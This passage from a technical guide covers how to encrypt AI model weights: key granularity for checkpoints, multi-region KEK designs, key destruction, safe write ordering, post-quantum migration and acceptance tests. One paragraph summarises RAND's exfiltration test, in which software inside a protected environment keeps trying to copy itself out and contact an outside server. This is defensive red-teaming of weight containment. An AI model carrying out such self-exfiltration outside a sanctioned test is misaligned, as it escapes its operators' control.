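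This became a practical concern in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the findings as theoretical and no threat to current systems. But Anthropic said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

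A separate set of findings remains secret. On 2 December, the White House's cyber office and two US security agencies said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the labs haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with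 enough computing power.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance seems to concern the published lattice work and not the secret findings. The labs' own statement is the main public assurance about the secret findings.

Outside experts disagree about which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes them but not RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA, so the list would look much the same without a new attack. Hurst's objection is good, and the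 NSA's public wording doesn't settle which algorithms are affected.

Nothing in these statements points to AES. The recommended remedy is to replace public-key algorithms, which wouldn't fix a weakness in AES, so a developer whose keys are all wrapped with AES has no reason to rewrap them. Three other parts of the system do need checking:

- **Keys wrapped with a public key.** The developer should rewrap these using ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for establishing keys, possibly in a hybrid that forces an attacker to break both an old and a new algorithm. In its middle size, each ML-KEM ciphertext takes up 1,088 bytes, which would add about 300 MB per checkpoint with tensor keys. Wrapping one KEK per checkpoint this way, and the data keys under that KEK with AES, avoids most of the increase.
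- **Connections to the KMS.** When the KMS returns a plain data key, only the encrypted connection protects it. Someone who recorded that connection could recover the key later, and rewrapping wouldn't help. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend moving connections to hybrid key exchange first, since an eavesdropper keeps whatever they have already recorded.
- **Signatures.** The CryptoTensors format signs its headers with Ed25519, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects. If forgery became practical, an attacker could swap experts and sign the result. The developer would have to sign every header again with another algorithm and make readers reject the old signatures. Hurst makes the same point about web certificates, where every client that still trusts the old root stays exposed even after it has the new one.

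The manifest's algorithm fields let operators search for checkpoints that use a given algorithm instead of investigating each one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls the ability to change algorithms a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

### Three ways to handle regions

The example has copies of its checkpoints in three regions. Suppose all three hold the same 2,000 checkpoints, with one data key per file.

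The first design copies the ciphertext unchanged and wraps each data key three times, once under a KEK in each region. A reader in Frankfurt uses Frankfurt's KEK, so it can keep working if the other regions are offline. If one region loses its KEK by accident, the developer can unwrap the data keys with another region's KEK and wrap them again under a new KEK in the affected region.

The second design replicates the KMS key. AWS's *Document history* describes multi-Region keys, which have the same ID and key material in each region, so one region can decrypt what another encrypted. Each data key then needs only one wrapped form, and the developer can copy the same manifest to every region. But each replica has its own access policy, so a careless policy in any region is enough to expose the data keys.

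The third design decrypts each file and encrypts it again under a new data key as it enters a region. Some cloud services can do part of this. For example, AWS lets customers choose a different KMS key when they copy a disk snapshot. If the developer encrypts files before uploading them, a copying job has to process 14 TB for each extra region, and it has access to all the weights unencrypted.

| | A KEK in each region | One replicated KMS key | Re-encryption on copy |
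|---|---|---|---|
| Data keys per checkpoint | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| Wrapped keys per checkpoint | 768 | 256, copied to each region | 768 |
| A leaked data key opens | One file, in all three regions | One file, in all three regions | One file, in one region |
| A leaked KEK opens | Every copy in all three regions | Every copy in all three regions | Every copy in one region |
| Deleting one checkpoint | Erase 768 wrapped keys | Erase 256 wrapped keys wherever there is a copy | Erase 768 wrapped keys |
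| Deleting everything | Destroy three KEKs | Destroy the replicas, then the primary key | Destroy three KEKs |

Re-encryption helps when a thief has a key from one region and files from another, but a thief with one region's files and its KEK can still decrypt all 2,000 checkpoints. Re-encryption also lets an operator withdraw one region's copy without affecting the others, which a contract or law may require.

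Re-encryption also makes repairs harder. When regions hold identical ciphertext, a developer can fix a damaged segment by copying the same bytes from another region, and can compare checksums between regions without any keys. Neither works after re-encryption. AWS documents a similar effect in S3. If a source object is unencrypted and the destination bucket encrypts it during replication, the copy gets a different ETag (an identifier that programs often use to compare objects), and applications that rely on the ETag need changes.

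For most developers, a KEK in each region seems the best of the three. It adds 512 wrapped keys per checkpoint, about 128 KB, and lets each region manage its own access. A replicated key is reasonable for a small team that would otherwise let three sets of records become inconsistent.

### Deleting data by destroying its key

Deleting 14 TB from three regions, along with every backup and old version, is slow and hard to verify. The developer can instead destroy the data key, after which nobody can read any copy of the ciphertext.

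Destroying a key deletes everything that key covers, and the developer can't use it to delete only part of that data. With one key per checkpoint, the developer can delete checkpoint 731 by destroying one key. With file keys, the same deletion means destroying 256. To keep that checkpoint's weights and delete only the 8 TB of momentum and variance, the developer first has to re-encrypt the 6 TB of weights, because each file key covers both. If one key covered a whole week of checkpoints, deleting one of them would mean re-encrypting all the others.

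Destroying a data key means erasing every copy of its wrapped form, including copies in backups, old manifest versions and other regions. In the first regional design, one forgotten copy in one region keeps the checkpoint readable everywhere. Wrapped keys in file headers are the hardest to erase, because every copy of the file includes one.

Destroying a KEK is more certain because it exists only inside the KMS, but it takes everything below it too. The developer can combine the two methods:

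1. Create a new KEK.
2. Rewrap the keys of the 1,999 checkpoints to keep, which is 511,744 file keys in each region.
3. Check that the new wrapped keys work.
4. Destroy the old KEK.

Every old copy of checkpoint 731's wrapped keys is now useless, even in forgotten backups. The new KEK has to be a separate KMS key, because rotating the old one in place keeps the old key material. AWS also waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a KMS key, so this method is unsuitable for urgent deletions. The developer can collect several checkpoints and delete them together every few months.

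Destroying a key doesn't stop anyone who already has the unencrypted data key from decrypting the checkpoint. It also doesn't delete a serving export made from the checkpoint, and the neighbouring checkpoints still contain nearly the same model.

### A safe order for writing

A save can fail at any point, so the order of the steps determines what a failure leaves behind. A key without data wastes 0.25 KB. Data without a key is lost for good once the plain key leaves memory. The wrapped key should therefore reach storage first:

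1. Choose the checkpoint ID and attempt number, and create a pending manifest.
2. Get the data keys and save their wrapped forms in at least two places.
3. Encrypt and upload the files, then record their lengths and checksums.
4. Fetch each wrapped key back from storage, have the KMS unwrap it, and decrypt one segment of its file.
5. Complete and sign the manifest.
6. Update the catalogue in a single step so that readers can see the new checkpoint.
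7. Erase the plain keys from memory, and only then delete any older checkpoint that this one replaces.

The fourth step has to use the stored copy of the key, because a test with the key still in memory would succeed even if the stored copy were corrupt. A failure before the sixth step leaves some unused keys and files, but readers still see the previous checkpoint.

Each region should repeat the last few steps independently. Storage services often copy objects in no particular order, so a manifest can reach Frankfurt an hour before the files it lists. Frankfurt's catalogue should show the checkpoint only after all 256 files and their local wrapped keys have arrived and passed a test decryption.

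To rewrap a key safely, the job writes the new wrapped key, tests it, updates the manifest, and only then erases the old one. The developer destroys the old KEK after every region has finished. To delete a checkpoint, the developer first removes it from the catalogue so that no reader tries to load it after its keys are gone, then destroys the keys, and then deletes the ciphertext.

### Finding orphaned keys and unreadable files

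Comparing a list of the stored files with a list of the manifest entries is enough to find most problems. With file keys, each list has 512,000 lines per region. An entry without a file is an orphaned key, usually left by a failed save. A file without an entry is more urgent because it may be unreadable. The comparison should skip anything recent enough to belong to a save in progress.

Automatically deleting orphaned keys can do more harm than keeping them. According to Snowflake, an Iceberg command for removing orphaned files could delete data that belonged to a renamed table. Iceberg 1.11 added an option to prevent this by putting a unique ID in each table's storage path. A similar mistake with wrapped keys could make the file unreadable in every region, so the clean-up job should match records by permanent ID and move orphaned keys to a holding area for a few months before erasing them.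 Each key takes up only 0.25 KB, so holding them that long uses little storage.

Matching lists don't prove that the keys work. A stronger check is to unwrap every data key with the KMS and use the keys to decrypt one segment of each file. For a region's 512,000 files, that means reading about 1.1 TB out of 28 PB and paying about $1.54 in KMS fees, so a developer could easily run it every month. It would catch a corrupt wrapped key, a disabled KEK or a policy that locks out legitimate readers. It would miss damage elsewhere in a file, which the lengths and checksums are meant to catch.

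With 560 million tensor keys, the developer would probably test a sample. If one key in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

A sample of that size is good at finding a systematic fault, such as a rewrapping job that skipped a batch, but would almost certainly miss a single lost key.

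## Three worked designs and how to test them

Published guidance on protecting model weights covers where to keep keys and who may use them, but none of the recommendations below specifies how much data one key should cover. A developer has to work that out from who reads the checkpoint, which leaks are likely and how fast the KMS is.

### What the guidance does specify

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in an HSM. In practice this means keeping the KEK in the HSM and storing the data keys wrapped. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends AES-256 and access controls that match how sensitive the data is. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights and restricting access by role, which implies access classes but not how many data keys each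 class should have.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it. The right-hand column is an inference from those requirements.

| Level | RAND's requirement for keys | Consequence for the key layout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A KMS protects all keys | Any of the four options can comply |
| 3 | Devices that hold keys run nothing less secure and serve no other organisation | The developer probably needs dedicated HSMs, which handle fewer requests per second |
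| 4 | A key generated inside a trusted execution environment encrypts the weights and never leaves it | Read literally, each environment needs its own encrypted copy |
| 5 | Nobody can recover a lost key | Losing a key destroys everything below it |

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the fifth level into a draft standard. They want AI accelerators to keep their keys in a secure element that the host computer can't read. For most other uses of cryptography, they defer to existing government frameworks and each organisation's own policies.

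In its advice on limiting how fast data can leave a secure environment, RAND warns that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, but doubts that 1% would be useful. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and RAND says they may change. Still, they suggest that a reasonable target is for one leaked data key to open less than 1% of a model, where this is easy to arrange.

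### Training checkpoints that only the laboratory's jobs read

The first design is for the 14 TB training checkpoints. The laboratory saves them often, and only its own training and evaluation jobs read them.

- **Access classes:** one for all training checkpoints, separate from the serving export. Within it, the job launcher lets each training server unwrap only its own file's key.
- **Data key:** one per 55 GB file, or 256 per checkpoint.
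- **Levels above:** one. A KEK in each region wraps the file keys directly, and the laboratory creates new KEKs at each major stage of training.
- **Wrapped keys:** in a signed sidecar manifest for each checkpoint, with a small catalogue of current versions.
- **Reopen the decision if:** the launcher can no longer give each server its own permissions, since a single checkpoint key would then be simpler.

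Finer-grained keys are worth using here because they limit an attacker on one training server to 0.4% of each checkpoint. They require 255 extra KMS requests per save and about 64 KB of records.

A single checkpoint key would be simpler to load and delete but would remove that limit. Shard keys would add 1,792 keys without separating the servers any further, since each server writes eight shards. With tensor keys, nearly every server would need nearly every key.

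Evaluation jobs are the weak point, because resharding may require all 256 keys. The laboratory should run these jobs under a separate role and on as few machines as possible.

### One model served from three regions

The second design is for the 2 TB serving export. A fleet of 1,000 replicas runs it, spread evenly over three regions.

- **Access classes:** one, because every replica needs the whole export.
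- **Data key:** one per 10 GB file, or 200 for the export. All three regions store the same ciphertext.
- **Levels above:** one. Each region has its own KEK, which wraps all 200 file keys.
- **Wrapped keys:** in a sidecar manifest of about 50 KB in each region, so the weight files stay identical everywhere.
- **Reopen the decision if:** fetching the keys for a full restart in one region would take more than a minute.

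This decision is closer than the first. File keys don't protect against an attacker who controls a replica, but they help when a single key leaks, for example in a crash report from a loader that fetches one key at a time and erases it after use. That key decrypts only 0.5% of the model, whereas a single export key would decrypt all of it. The extra keys cost about 60 cents per full restart, which seems worth it.

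With one key per tensor, a leaked key would expose about 29 MB, but this design would require either 70 million requests per full restart or a local KEK that opens the whole export.

A replicated KMS key is the main alternative to separate regional KEKs. AWS suggests considering one for disaster recovery, and it would reduce the number of wrapped keys from 600 to 200. But AWS says single-region keys are the best fit for most needs, and with separate KEKs, a developer can replace the Frankfurt key after an incident without involving the other regions. Separate KEKs also work in a custom key store, which doesn't support replicated keys. A developer who prefers replication has to choose it before creating the key, because AWS can't convert an existing single-region key into a replicated one.

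If one region had to start all 1,000 replicas, fetching the keys would take 20 seconds at the usual AWS quota but nearly two minutes through a custom key store. A developer who moved to dedicated HSMs to meet RAND's third level would therefore have to reconsider the file keys or accept a slower restart.

### Encrypted weights on a customer's hardware

In the third design, the developer ships the 2 TB export to customers who run it on their own machines.

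- **Access classes:** one per customer, limited to approved serving software on hardware that passes attestation. A customer's private adapter gets a class of its own.
- **Data key:** one for each customer's entire copy.
- **Levels above:** one. Each customer has a KEK in the developer's KMS, which only the key broker can use.
- **Wrapped keys:** in the file headers, so the copy carries everything it needs except permission.
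- **Reopen the decision if:** someone publishes a practical attack on the customer's trusted hardware.

A coarse key suits this design because running a model requires full access to its weights, as Anthropic explains in its paper on confidential inference. With file keys, the broker would have to release all 200 to the same software at the same time, and an attacker who broke into that software's protected memory would get them all. The software would also have more keys to erase when the customer's access ended.

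*Tessera* (2026), a design for running models on edge devices, also uses one random key per model. It encrypts that key under the device's RSA public key and ties it to a particular application. Two of its choices don't suit this case. It encrypts the weights with AES in counter mode, which doesn't detect tampering by itself, so a developer would want AES-GCM or a separate check. It also relies on an RSA private key fused into the device's chip. A temporary key pair for each release, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, is easier to move to a post-quantum algorithm.

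Encrypting a separate copy for each customer takes a few minutes of computing time and 2 TB of storage per copy. Sending every customer the same ciphertext would save work, but if one customer leaked the data key, that key would also open copies that former customers had kept. When a contract ends, the developer can disable that customer's KEK at once and delete it later.

The hardware is a bigger risk than the number of keys. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, but here the customer has the machine. RAND bars third-party services from accessing weights from its third level up. At its fifth level, it expects on-premises copies to run inside specialised HSMs built for machine learning, but it knew of none that existed. A developer who needs that level of protection shouldn't ship the weights on current hardware, however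 it arranges the keys.

### The designs compared

| | Training checkpoints | Three-region fleet | Customer hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data keys per checkpoint or export | 256 | 200 | 1 per customer |
| KMS requests at a cold start | 256 for a job resuming in the same layout | 200,000 across three regions | 1 per replica, through the broker |
| Largest exposure from one leaked data key | 55 GB, or 0.4% of a checkpoint | 10 GB, or 0.5% of the export | 2 TB, the whole model |
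| Data to re-encrypt after that leak | 55 GB | 10 GB | 2 TB |

The request counts assume one loader per training server or replica. In the first two designs, the developer also has to copy the re-encrypted file to every region and delete the old versions. Re-encryption helps least in the third design, because the customer may keep the old ciphertext.

### Six acceptance tests

The tests should use a dummy checkpoint with the real tensor names, shapes and file sizes but random weights, so that a mistake can't expose the real weights. The one-minute limit is the same as in the second design.

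| Test | Pass criterion | Design error that a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Leak one key at each level | Each key opens only the data listed for it, and the team can find all of that data from the manifest | Software reuses data keys, or one KEK covers two classes |
| Restart the whole fleet | Every replica has its keys within a minute, after about 200,000 unwraps in total | Too many loaders or keys for the KMS, or badly timed retries |
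| Load under a different processor layout | Every tensor matches the original bit for bit | Associated data or permissions depend on the old layout |
| Swap a file or substitute an old one | The loader stops before the model runs | Associated data omits the position, or the reader doesn't check the current version |
| Request a key from a forbidden class | The KMS or broker refuses and records the attempt | A role's permissions are too broad, or the broker checks only the machine |
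| Restore from one region alone | A different team loads the newest checkpoint while the other regions are unreachable | A key, manifest or login service exists in only one region |

**Leaking a key.** The tester gets one unencrypted key, all the ciphertext and all the wrapped keys, but no access to the KMS. A data key is easy to supply, but a real KEK can't be exported from the KMS, so the tester needs a copy of the key hierarchy under a KEK whose value they know. AWS allows this by letting customers import their own key material. In the third design, the tester should also try one customer's data key on another customer's copy.

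This test measures what an attacker could read after stealing the files. RAND describes tests of whether an attacker could get the files out at all. At RAND's fourth level, software inside the protected environment continually tries to copy itself out and contact an outside server, while a team looks for other routes by hand. The control catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues build on also requires regular exfiltration tests. A developer needs both kinds of test, because blocking every test copy at the network doesn't show how the keys divide the data.

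**Restarting the fleet.** The team has to empty every cache first, or the test will pass without using the KMS much. It should start the replicas in their usual regions, then start all 1,000 in one region, as might happen after a regional failure. If the start is slow and the KMS log shows 1.6 million unwraps instead of 200,000, eight processes in each replica are probably fetching the same keys. If the count is right, the quota or the retry timing is the likelier cause.

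The team should record memory use as well as time. When Zhu and colleagues loaded Qwen3-32B into PyTorch, version 1 of their encrypted format raised peak memory from about 60 to 181 GiB. A host that can load the unencrypted model could therefore run out of memory when loading the encrypted one.

**Changing the layout.** The team saves a checkpoint with 2,048 processes and loads it twice with 64, first with a slice of every matrix on each process and then with whole experts on each. The original job records a checksum for each complete tensor, and the team compares these with checksums of the loaded tensors. If decryption fails, the associated data may contain a process number or file path that has changed. If decryption succeeds but a checksum differs, the metadata probably points to the wrong bytes. If the KMS denies access, the evaluation role may have inherited permissions meant for one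 training server.

**Swapping and ageing files.** One swapped file isn't enough. The tester should:

- exchange two segments within a file, along with their tags
- exchange two files along with their wrapped keys
- cut off the end of a file
- replace a whole checkpoint, including its signed manifest, with last week's.

The last case is the easiest to miss, because only a comparison with the catalogue can detect it. An ordinary safetensors loader also needs a test. Zhu and colleagues designed their format so that such a loader can open an encrypted file, but it then reads the ciphertext as weights. The serving software should refuse to start a model loaded that way.

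**Requesting a forbidden key.** A serving host requests a training checkpoint's key from the KMS, once with the correct label and once with a false one. Both requests should fail. The tester then sends the same request from a permitted role, which should succeed. Without the permitted request, a misspelled key ID would look like working access control. The tester should use real staff credentials, as RAND recommends for outside security teams from its third level up, because an account created for the test won't have the permissions that real accounts accumulate over the years.

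On customer hardware, the tester requests the key from the broker using an unapproved program, and again using the approved program with different arguments. Thiergart and colleagues add hardware checks on a sample of accelerators before the buyer accepts them. The checks confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. A developer should ask for the same checks on the model of accelerator that the customer uses.

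**Restoring from one region.** Restoring an encrypted SQL Server database in a second AWS region, like restoring a checkpoint, depends on a chain of keys. According to the summary in AWS News Feed's *Managing SQL Server Encryption Keys Across AWS Regions for Disaster Recovery* (2026), operators restore the certificates and private keys before the database, then run queries to confirm that the chain works. Operators can restore a checkpoint in the same order, starting with the KEK and manifest, then the weight files, and ending with a test decryption.

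AWS also notes that copying an entire server to the second region copies the top database key too. A drill that starts from a cloned server can therefore pass even if nobody has backed up the keys separately. The checkpoint team should start from empty machines and disable the other regions' KEKs rather than just block the network, which might miss a forgotten connection. Disabling a key, unlike deleting it, is reversible.

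The drill should use the newest checkpoint and one from an earlier training stage. AWS never replicates a KMS key automatically, so a KEK created for the latest stage may exist in only one region. The older checkpoint tests whether the KEK that wrapped its keys still exists.

RAND's fifth level forbids any alternative way to retrieve a lost key. The first two designs may not meet this requirement, because one region can rebuild another's wrapped keys. If a developer aiming for that level removes this ability, the team needs a different test. It destroys one dummy file key and confirms that one file becomes unreadable, then destroys a dummy KEK and confirms that the loss is limited to that KEK's region and training stage.
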